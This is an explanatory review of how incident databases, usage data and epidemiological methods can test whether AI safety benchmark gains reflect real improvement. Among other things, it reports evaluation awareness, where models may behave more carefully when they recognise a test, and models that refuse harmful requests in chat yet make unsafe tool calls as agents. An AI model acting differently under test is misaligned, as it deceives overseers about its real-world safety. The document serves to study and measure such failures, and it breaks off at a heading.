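# Deployment incidents and usage data as a check on AI safety benchmark gains

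## What it means for field data to confirm a safety score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, meant to measure how often an AI model behaves unsafely. Typically, researchers send the model several hundred requests it ought to refuse, and a grader (a person or, more often, another model) labels each answer as refusal or compliance. The score is the share of requests the model refused. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on such pass/fail rates. Some suites average several benchmarks into one number. HELM Safety averages five, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read the result as a measurement of how safe a model is.

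A *benchmark gain* is an improvement in such a score from one model or version to the next. For example, the share of unsafe answers on a test might drop from 10% to 5%. If the failure that the test stands for has also become rarer in real use, it is a *solved failure*, though it may still occur. If the score has improved without a matching fall in that failure in real use, the test is a *gamed benchmark*, which can happen without anyone intending it.

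A solved failure and a gamed benchmark can produce the same safety score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Telling the two cases apart requires *field data*, meaning any record of how a model behaves, or how people misuse it, in real use.

### How a score can rise while behaviour in use stays put

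Training on the test is the simplest way for a model to gain on a safety benchmark without becoming safer. Developers train models on text from the public web, which includes published benchmark prompts. A model can learn to refuse those prompts and their close variants without learning to refuse the wider class of requests they came from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "adaptive overfitting", in which a team runs the same benchmark many times while tuning a model and keeps the settings that score best. This fits the model to the benchmark even if no test prompt enters the training data.

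How much this inflates scores seems to vary a lot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which screen prompts for a larger model, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones, and found a pattern consistent with severe overfitting to the public ones. But when *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced the prompts of a 2024 benchmark with modernised ones, 14 models scored only 0.06 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The modernised prompts may still closely resemble the old ones, so a small drop does not rule out inflation. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), fixed refusal tests taken together correlated at 0.73 with a benchmark of freshly generated prompts, but one of them, LlamaGuard-1, did not correlate at all. These correlations are across models, so a benchmark could rank models sensibly and still exaggerate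 the improvement from one version to the next.

Narrow coverage is a different problem, because a score can be accurate for everything the test contains and still miss risks outside it. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only risks that their designers had defined in advance. People have since started using models as agents, which act through software tools as well as answering in text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available, such as functions that place a trade or change a student's grade. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. With tools available, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests that each model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Some of the gap may come from wording, since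 the tool versions name specific tools. The experiment is also itself a test, with a very simple agent set-up. Still, a developer could raise such a model's chat score without changing how it behaves as an agent.

Another problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test as a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves with users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and in all six the classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. This does not show that the models act on the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the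 researchers measured. Fresh prompts help against training on the test and broader ones help with coverage, but field data has most to add on evaluation awareness, because even a new and broad test can still look like a test.

### Direction, size and cause

People who say that field data "confirmed" a benchmark gain may be making any of three claims, which need quite different evidence. All three concern the failure rate in use, which is the number of failures divided by *exposure*, the amount of use in which the failure could have happened (counted in conversations, for instance). The old model's rate is $r_0$ and the new model's is $r_1$.

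The weakest claim is that the failure became rarer in use, $r_1 < r_0$. A drop in reported failures does not establish this, because the number of reports also depends on how much people use the model and how often they report failures.

A claim about size is stronger. If the share of unsafe answers on the benchmark went from $b_0$ to $b_1$, the claim is that $r_1/r_0$ is about equal to $b_1/b_0$, so that a halving on the test goes with a halving in use. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, and a calculation they propose helps to explain why. They multiply the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of that kind of request in real conversations:

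$$\text{estimated rate} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they give a refusal rate of 97.8% for self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm makes up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Now imagine a new version that refuses two percentage points more in just one of these categories. If the category is self-harm, the formula predicts one unsafe answer fewer per 100,000 queries. If it is sexual content, it predicts about 119 fewer. A benchmark that gives each category equal weight would register exactly the same gain. (Two of the four results printed in the paper, for sexual content and for violence, do not follow from its own formula, but the point survives the correction.)

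The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which is what is in doubt. Its result is therefore a prediction to check against field data and cannot replace that data.

The strongest claim is that the rate fell because the model changed. Testing it requires comparing $r_1$ with the rate the old model would have had over the same weeks, with the same users and safeguards, and nobody observes that rate directly. Users change their habits, people bent on misuse move to another service, and developers put new filters in front of the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00 entirely because API moderation blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. A filter like that may well make the failure rarer in ordinary use too, but the improvement comes from the filter, and anyone who runs the same model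 without it gets none of the benefit.

### Crash tests, where the check worked

Researchers have checked a car safety test score against real harm, with considerable success. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, has run a side-impact test since 2003. A 1,500 kg barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup, strikes the driver's side of the car at 50 km/h. The institute then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on the dummies' readings, how well their heads were protected and the damage to the car's structure. Only 17% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating when the programme began, but every vehicle tested in 2010 did. From these ratings alone, we can't tell whether carmakers had simply learned to pass one particular collision.

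*IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared the ratings with deaths on US roads from 2000 to 2009. It covered 72 groups of car models, all with side airbags for head and torso as standard, so the presence of an airbag could not explain any difference. The deaths came from a federal census of fatal crashes, which includes vehicle identification numbers that show the exact model. The study measured exposure in registered vehicle years and in the number of drivers in left-side crashes, estimated from a national sample of police reports. The table gives the results by driver protection rating.

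| Driver rating | Driver deaths, left-side crashes | Deaths per million registered vehicle years | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 4.35 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 6.81 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 12.32 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 17.11 | 347 |

Teoh and Lund estimated that drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated cars, after controlling for the driver's age and gender and the vehicle's type and weight. The reduction compared with poor-rated cars was 64% for acceptable cars and 49% for marginal ones. They measured deaths both per registered car and per crash. If good-rated cars were also more likely to have electronic stability control, which prevents crashes, they would show fewer deaths per registered car even if their sides were no stronger. Counting deaths per crash removes most of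 that effect, and the two measures agreed closely.

That is strong evidence on direction and fairly good evidence on cause. Some doubt remains, because riskier drivers may choose poor-rated cars and have more violent crashes in them, and age and gender capture only part of this. Good-rated cars also had lower death rates in frontal and rear crashes, which the test does not simulate, and this could point to some other difference between the cars. Teoh and Lund answer that a stronger passenger compartment helps in many kinds of crash. The rating for vehicle structure was indeed the only component that still predicted driver deaths significantly once they put all the components into one model. (The institute was evaluating its own test here, though with death records that it did not compile.)

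The study provides less evidence about the size of the effect, since a "good" rating does not predict a specific number of deaths. A 2019 analysis by Teoh and Arbelaez used the underlying crash measurements instead of the ratings. Mueller reports that lower measurements went with lower death risk, and that the level of each measurement mattered, not just whether a car reached a rating threshold. We would not expect the test to predict death risk so well if carmakers had merely tuned their cars to just reach the threshold.

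Totals can hide an improvement of this kind. Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez (2015), in *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts*, note that 93% of 2012–2014 models had a good rating, yet side impacts accounted for about a quarter of occupant deaths in 2012. Older cars stay on the road for years, and that share can hold steady while deaths of every kind become rarer.

European evidence is more mixed. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared Euro NCAP star ratings with injuries in two-car collisions. Because both cars are in the same collision, this paired design controls for much of the difference in severity between crashes. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, found that the risk of severe or fatal injury fell by 12% per star, but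 found no relation between stars and the risk of any injury. The relation with serious consequences grew stronger when they excluded minor neck injuries, which the stars did not reflect. Real injury data thus showed another case of narrow coverage. A 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, *Developments in car crash safety*, used a much larger sample of 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star than in two-star cars (±4 percentage points), and the risk of death was 40% lower (±16 points).

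By contrast, *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Seguí-Gómez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010) found no statistically significant relation between Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury in 1,259 British cases. However, its confidence intervals were wide. For one of the lower head-injury ratings, the odds of serious injury were 0.6 times those for the best rating, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.7. An effect as large as the Swedish one falls well within that interval, so the British study does not refute the Swedish result. Its sample, though well documented, was too small to settle the question.

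The successful studies were possible mostly because of record-keeping. Researchers knew the car model in every crash. Police, hospitals and a federal agency recorded the crashes and injuries, and the manufacturers had no say in what they recorded. Researchers could also estimate exposure from registrations and crash samples, or control for it by comparing the two cars in one collision. With AI, a user who acts on bad advice from a chatbot may not know which version gave it, no outside body routinely records the event, and usually only the developer knows how many conversations took place.

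### What benchmark developers hear back

The people who build AI safety benchmarks mostly lack this kind of feedback. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them, in academia and industry, between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The participants wanted their benchmarks to measure progress and allow comparison between models, but often could not tell whether anyone used them that way. One, who had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

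The interviews also covered external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test. Among the threats to it, the developers expected harmful content and ideas of harm to change over time, and they worried even more about prompts leaking into training data and about tests on which every model now does well. Yet only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each dataset he published an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited cost and weak incentives, and one pointed to the difficulty of getting new data. Industry participants said that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks.

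The five people were recruited through professional networks and social media and described their own work, so they cannot represent the field. But their accounts point to a problem. Companies hold the logs that could show whether a benchmark still tracks real failures, yet Li and colleagues observe that companies rarely share their internal evaluations or let outsiders examine them.

Outsiders therefore work with several partial kinds of field data. Public incident databases collect accounts, many from the press, of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. User reports are complaints, ratings and posts from people who encountered a failure themselves. Abuse-monitoring statistics are a provider's counts of accounts banned, outputs blocked or reports filed with authorities. Production traffic is the conversations and agent runs that a deployed model handles, and grading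 a sample of it gives a failure rate. Some developers forecast before a release how often a failure will occur in use, then check the forecast against production traffic. Close investigation of a single incident can reveal a failure that no benchmark covered, but one incident can't give a failure rate.

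## What an incident count measures

Most of the field data that outsiders can see comes as a count, such as the number of incidents a database added in a year or the number of complaints about a product. Such a count depends on how often the model fails, how much people use it, and how many of its failures someone notices and records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both start from this problem and borrow from epidemiology, where case counts likewise rise both when a disease spreads and when more people get tested.

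The factors multiply. Suppose users fall into groups, such as people who chat with a model and people who run it as an agent, and call a typical group $g$. The number of reports to expect over some period is

$$\text{expected reports} = \sum_g E_g \times r_g \times d_g \times s_g$$

$E_g$ is the group's exposure, such as its number of conversations, and $r_g$ is its failure rate. $d_g$ is the chance that someone notices a failure, and $s_g$ is the chance that a noticed failure gets reported and recorded. The product $d_g \times s_g$ is the reporting probability. The actual count will vary randomly around the expected count.

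A safety benchmark measures at most part of $r_g$. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed focus on predefined risks, and 68% of them use isolated single-turn exchanges. But in several of the suicides that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies, the conversations ran to thousands of messages. A benchmark score also does not measure the other three factors, although the change that improved the score may well affect them. If a developer trains away the blatant failures, those that remain may be subtler. People would then notice a smaller share of them, and reports would fall faster than failures.

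### When use and reporting both grow

A hypothetical model fails 20 times per million conversations and has a billion conversations a year, so it fails 20,000 times a year. If one failure in 1,000 reaches a public record, the record contains 20. The developer then releases a new version that fails only 10 times per million conversations. Use has meanwhile grown to 3 billion conversations a year, so there are 30,000 failures, and because the press now follows the subject, one in 500 is recorded. The record for that year contains 60 failures, three times as many as before, even though the failure rate per conversation has halved.

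Dividing the number of reports by the number of conversations doesn't correct for changes in how often people report failures. Here it gives 20 reports per billion conversations in both years, because the failure rate halved while the probability of reporting a failure doubled. Even someone with perfect usage figures would conclude that nothing had changed. Changes in reporting can also create a false improvement. If use and the failure rate stay the same but people report half as often, the count halves and the failure appears half as common.

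Exposure is measurable in principle. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage, and Abraham and colleagues used it to convert incident counts into rates. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents per month in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, was essentially flat, while the number per million miles driven fell. They take this as a sign that growing deployment, not worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. The evidence for a real fall is weak, because chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27% of the time if there were no underlying trend. Outsiders have no equivalent of the mileage reports for chatbots.

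The reporting probability is even harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, create a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definitions. If half the cases that reach each filter pass it, 1 in 64 enters the database. If that share rises from 50% to 60% at every filter, the number of entries roughly triples, even though the change would be hard to notice at any single filter.

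A rough calculation by Yu and colleagues gives an idea of how little may get through. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users and about 3.6 million queries a year, and assume that 1% of these are attempts to trick the model into reproducing copyrighted material. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave in to 0.6% of such attempts on a benchmark. That comes to roughly 220 failures a year. They put the chance that an alleged infringement ends in a lawsuit or a payment at about 0.2%, by comparing federal copyright cases with takedown notices. Anyone counting lawsuits would therefore see fewer than one every two years, and would learn almost nothing if the failure rate halved. (The inputs are guesses to the nearest power of ten or so, and the 1% is really the share of all jailbreak attempts, whatever their subject.)

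Some failures are rarely recorded as incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that its sources are skewed towards acute, alarming and legally visible events. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or slow and subtle persuasion, rarely produces a single event to report. An incident count is therefore very unlikely to show whether a benchmark gain on that kind of harm is real.

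#### Whether the bias stays constant

Mengesha and colleagues have a partial answer. If the reporting probability is low but stable, it cancels when we compare two periods. For example, if a database catches one failure in 1,000 in both years and the failure rate halves, the incident count adjusted for use will also halve. They are right, and this is why trends are more trustworthy than levels. But it is disputed whether reporting is anywhere near stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The proposal suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, so that under-reporting is growing. If so, incident counts will tend to make newer models look safer than they are.

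Self-driving cars offer a way to test whether the database catches a constant share of collisions, because California also requires companies to report every collision within ten days. If the share were constant, the database's monthly counts would rise and fall with the official ones. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.123. They also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion", and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is a poor result for the database, but it doesn't measure how much the share changed. The database had only zero to four self-driving incidents a month, some of them outside California, and with numbers that small the correlation would be weak even if reporting had been constant.

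One way around the problem is to compare the failure that the developer worked on with one that it left alone. Suppose that in the example above, a second kind of failure stays at 20 per million throughout. Use triples and reporting doubles for it too, so its reports rise from 20 to 120. Reports of the treated failure rose from 20 to 60, half as many as there would have been without the developer's work, so an analyst can detect the halving without knowing exposure or reporting rates. The crash studies used the same logic when they compared two cars in one collision. But the method only works if reporting changed equally for both failures. A lawsuit over chatbots and suicide, for instance, will prompt many more reports about suicide than about bad tax advice.

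### When the user mix changes

Even a record of every failure can mislead if it combines different uses. In the next example, a model's failure rate again halves, this time in each of two kinds of use. Rates are failures per 100,000 conversations or agent runs.

| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Share of use before | Share of use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 1 | 0.5 | 95% | 70% |
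| Agent use | 100 | 50 | 5% | 30% |
| All use | 5.95 | 15.35 | 100% | 100% |

The overall rate before is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$, and afterwards it is $0.70 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 50 = 15.35$. It rises by a factor of 2.6 even though each kind of use is half as risky as it was a year earlier, because agent use, the riskier kind, grew from 5% to 30% of the total.

Epidemiologists deal with this by *standardising*, as they do when comparing death rates in countries with younger and older populations. Applying the new failure rates to the old user mix gives $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 50 = 2.975$, exactly half of 5.95. This figure is better for judging a benchmark gain, since the benchmark score doesn't depend on who will use the model. The relevant figure for how much harm the model does in the world is 15.35. A developer could honestly report either, so it matters a good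 deal that it says which.

Standardising requires a failure rate for every group in both periods, so it can't be done if one kind of use didn't exist in the earlier period. It also corrects only for the groups the analyst separated. If "agent use" shifted from booking meetings to running code on company servers, the failure rate for agents would rise because the mix of tasks had changed, just as the overall rate did.

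If some uses become safer and others riskier, the choice of mix can even decide whether the overall failure rate rises or falls. Suppose the rate drops from 1 to 0.2 in ordinary use but climbs from 100 to 110 in agent use. The overall rate then falls by about 4% at the old mix but rises by about 8% at the new one. Both figures are correct, and in such a case it is better to give the rates for the two uses separately than to look for one number. Separate rates are most needed for chat and agent use, because Gupta and colleagues found that models that refuse a harmful request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools.

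### How many failures it takes to see a change

Serious failures are rare, and counts of rare events are noisy. If a model's failures go from 8 one month to 4 the next, that could easily be luck. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real change, and statisticians use it to work out how large a sample they need. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

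Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, derive formulas for this. For events that occur independently of one another, with the same exposure in both periods, their result comes down to

$$\text{failures needed before} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (1 + 1/\rho)}{(\ln \rho)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the new failure rate divided by the old one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a halved rate, $\rho = 0.5$, and the formula gives 49 failures before the change and about 25 after. (A simpler version without logarithms gives 47 before, so the choice of formula hardly matters.) At one failure per million conversations, 49 failures take 49 million conversations in each period. Smaller improvements need far more, as the table shows.

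| True fall in failure rate | Failures needed before | Failures expected after | Conversations per period, at one failure per million before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 20 million |
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 49 million |
| 25% | 221 | 166 | 221 million |
| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 | 1.5 billion |

The failures counted here are only those that someone has found. A developer that wants to find them by grading its own traffic would have to grade all 49 million conversations and then correct for the grader's errors. An outsider who depends on a database that catches one failure in 1,000 needs 49 billion conversations per period. Common failures require far less data. If a model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 conversations, grading 49,000 conversations from each version is enough. Field data can therefore check gains on frequent, mild failures with fairly little grading, but the failures that people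 fear most are often too rare to check this way.

The table's figures are also too optimistic, because they hold only if failures occur independently, and in practice failures cluster. One user finds a trick that works and repeats it 500 times, or the trick spreads on a forum. Cundill and Alexander give the example of a hookworm vaccine trial that counts worm eggs in stool samples, where a few people carry most of the worms. To detect a 30% reduction with 90% power, the trial needs 505 people in each arm. If the eggs were distributed among people at random, it would need only 3 by the same formula. Similarly, we can learn little about other users from thousands of failures that come from a few dozen accounts.

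#### When the count is zero

When a developer or a database reports no failures in $n$ trials, that limits how high the failure rate can be, but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives almost exactly $3/n$, which is known as the *rule of three*. After a million conversations without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 per million.

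A count of zero incidents is often less reassuring than it sounds. If the old model failed once per million conversations, a sample of a million would still contain no failures 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is now below one in 2 million takes 6 million conversations without a failure. For any claim of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

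Whether failures are detected matters more for incident databases. The rule of three assumes that any failure would have been seen. If only one failure in 1,000 gets recorded, an empty record after a billion conversations supports a limit of 3 per million, the same as a million conversations that someone checked. Drug regulators face the same problem because doctors and patients choose whether to report suspected side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate a side effect's frequency, and recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in studies instead. A side effect that no study observed may therefore get a higher official frequency than it really has. Regulators evidently prefer an overestimate to a figure that depends on who chose to report.

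### Reports that have not arrived yet

Failures take time to appear in incident records. A user has to realise what went wrong, a journalist has to write about it or a lawyer has to file a complaint, and an editor has to add the case. Any count of recent failures is therefore incomplete, and more cases are missing from more recent months.

Suppose that 100 failures occur every month and all of them eventually reach a database, with 30 arriving in the same month, 30 in the next, 20 in the one after that and the last 20 a month later. At the end of June, the database will contain 100 failures for March, 80 for April, 60 for May and 30 for June. The count falls by 70% even though the failure rate is constant. If the developer released a new model in April, the decline would make that model look safer than the previous one, because the reporting delay always favours the newest version.

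Abraham and colleagues correct for this with *nowcasting*, a method that public-health agencies use to estimate current infections from incomplete reports. They use past incidents to estimate how long reports usually take, then scale up the counts for recent months. In the example, June's 30 reports are 30% of the eventual total, so the estimate for June is 100. The self-driving incidents in their data took an average of 170 days to be reported, so the correction would have to cover many months.

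Scaling up the count also scales up its random error. The 30 reports observed for June could by chance have been 20 or 40, which puts the estimate anywhere between roughly 65 and 135. The correction also assumes that reporting delays haven't changed. If journalists watch a new release closely and report its failures within days, June's 30 reports might be nearly all there will ever be, and the estimate of 100 would be far too high.

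A cruder method avoids the guesswork by counting, for both versions, only the reports that arrived within a fixed period after the failure, such as 90 days. Both counts are then incomplete to the same degree, as long as reporting delays haven't changed. However, the comparison has to wait until 90 days after the last failure in the sample, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### Misusers who adapt

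The examples so far treat failures like accidents, which happen to users at a certain rate. Misuse is different because the user wants the failure and will try to cause it.

Suppose 100 people each want a harmful answer and will try up to 20 times, stopping when they succeed. The old model complies with half of such requests, so practically everyone succeeds, after two attempts on average. The new model complies with one request in ten, a fivefold improvement that a benchmark of single requests would measure correctly, but 88 of the 100 people still succeed. The failure rate per request has fallen by 80%, while the number of people who got what they wanted has fallen by 12%. The difference arises because people respond to the better model by trying more often, making nearly 900 requests in total instead of about 200. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which real ones aren't.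 A model that refuses a request for a good reason may also refuse all its rewordings, and then much more of the benchmark gain would carry over to the number of people who succeed.

Incident counts can also change because misusers switch providers. If half of them move to a competitor, the first provider's misuse halves without it having changed anything, and the competitor's misuse rises without any change in its model. A benchmark gain may itself cause the switch. In that case, the first provider's failure rate does fall, but total harm might not.

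Misuse is also underreported. The person best placed to notice that a model gave out something dangerous is the one who asked for it, and they have no reason to report it. Records therefore depend on the provider's monitoring or on victims, who seldom know which model an attacker used. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method fails for intentional harm for this reason. It assumes that risk builds up through recorded use, but attackers don't disclose their use and failed attacks go unreported. When the researchers applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could classify neither. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using what they call a rather weak denominator, the general population instead of the people fraudsters had targeted.

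### Predicting the field rate from the score

Because field rates are hard to observe, several researchers have tried to calculate them. Yu and colleagues, for example, weight a model's failures on test prompts by the prevalence of such requests and call the result a calibrated frequency. In the count formula's terms, this estimates failures per query, with no reporting step. The short table in the body of their paper has the right prevalences but swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. The full table in the appendix pairs them correctly for Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. The last column below follows from the formula.

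| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Predicted unsafe answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by four percentage points, but the predictions differ by a factor of almost ten. Yu and colleagues stress that WildChat is not a representative sample and that they want to show this contrast, not give precise estimates. The size of the benchmark is another reason for caution. The self-harm refusal rates they list for 20 models are all multiples of 1/90, so the benchmark probably has 90 self-harm prompts. Claude 3 Haiku's rate of 97.8% would then mean that it failed on two of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.3%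 to 8%. The prediction of 1.1 per 100,000 could therefore be anything from 0.1 to 4, even if the prompts were a fair sample of what users ask. A benchmark of that size is too small to show whether a new version had halved the failure rate.

A newer example in the same paper, about American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice, takes the number of users into account. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies below the standard of "good" 12.5% of the time. But the paper estimates that the OpenAI model has about 46,000 such interactions a month and Anthropic's has 2,300, and that the potential harm, weighted by severity, is about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model. If incident reports mentioned OpenAI's model 14 times as often, that would not be evidence that it was less safe.

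Mengesha and colleagues went further and estimated a change over time. They asked in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. No source records this, so they combined partial ones. They estimated the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic, its share of American users, and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's figures, they took the share of undesired responses as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gave about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

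Failures rose by two thirds while the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. This is the pattern from the first worked example with real inputs, and it shows how more tragedies can appear in the news even as models become safer. Mengesha and colleagues consider the inputs quite uncertain, so they allow for errors of up to a factor of two in failures and 1.5 in exposure. They then give a 59% weight to growing exposure with a falling rate, 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear answer. Applying OpenAI's figures to all users could add further error, because its share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Most of the well-known suicides involved teenagers, many of whom use other companies' companion chatbots, which are designed to agree with them.

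However, the estimate is circular as a check on a benchmark gain. The whole fall in the rate comes from the shares of undesired responses, which OpenAI measured on conversations it described as "challenging". The calculation would have produced the same decline if the newer models had improved only on those conversations. Like the predictions from Yu and colleagues' formula, the estimate still needs to be checked against an independent observation of failures in use.

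### Four combinations of score and field rate

Such an observation can agree or disagree with the benchmark in four ways. In the table, "field rate" means the measured rate, with any gaps and delays in the measurement.

| Benchmark score | Field rate | Obvious reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Lower | Solved failure | New filters; misusers left; safer user mix; less reporting; late reports still missing |
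| Better | Not lower | Gamed benchmark | Riskier user mix; more reporting; too few failures to detect a fall; misusers try more often |
| Not better | Lower | The benchmark missed a real improvement | New filters; safer user mix; less reporting; late reports still missing |
| Not better | Not lower | The failure persists | A real improvement that neither the test nor the count could register |

Developers hope to see a better benchmark score matched by a lower field rate, but it's easy to accept this too quickly as evidence that the model improved. Just after a release, the field rate is more likely than usual to have fallen for other reasons. Some recent incidents haven't been reported yet, and a developer that has worked on a failure may well have added a filter at the same time. The benchmark could even have been gamed while the field rate fell for one of these reasons, which would make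 the two improvements unrelated. Waiting for late reports and comparing with a failure that the developer left alone would remove some of these doubts.

When the benchmark score improves but the field rate doesn't fall, it is worth checking the user mix and the number of failures before suspecting the benchmark. A shift towards agents can more than offset a real halving of failures. Small counts are also hard to interpret. A drop from 12 failures to 10 is consistent with both no change in the underlying rate and a halving of it, so it is too little evidence to conclude that the benchmark was gamed or that the failure was solved.

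Several things can explain a lower field rate without a better benchmark score. Many models already refuse nearly every prompt on the older benchmarks, so their scores have little room to improve. A test of predefined risks also doesn't measure progress on other risks. And a filter outside the model would lower the field rate without changing the score if the testers ran the model without it.

If neither the benchmark score nor the incident count improves, the failure usually remains. But suppose a model already refused 99% of the test prompts, and its developer then fixed a failure that appears only in long conversations. If use tripled and newspapers began covering the subject that same year, the score would stay at 99% and reports would go up, so neither measure would show the improvement.

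## Public databases of AI incidents

The three best-known public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on published news, but they differ in who finds the stories, who decides which ones describe an incident, and how they combine several stories about one event. These choices affect the totals so much that a count is hard to interpret without knowing how the database produced it.

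### From a news story to an entry

AIID follows the example of aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. Its definition of an incident covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post about such an event. An editor then opens a new incident or adds the report to an existing one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in AIID in March 2025 and found between 1 and 58 reports for each.

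By mid-2026, just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors apparently submit a case when they happen to read about it, rather than searching for cases. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that the search for more articles about an incident ended when the articles added nothing new or time ran out.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way, with public submissions and editorial review, but it also collects controversies.

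The OECD monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its news comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident if AI led to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, or neither.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles about the same event as separate events if they appear further apart. For example, if a newspaper reports a suicide linked to a chatbot, the family sues six months later, and a court rules the following year, the monitor could log three incidents, while an AIID editor would normally attach all three stories to one.

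### Why the counts differ

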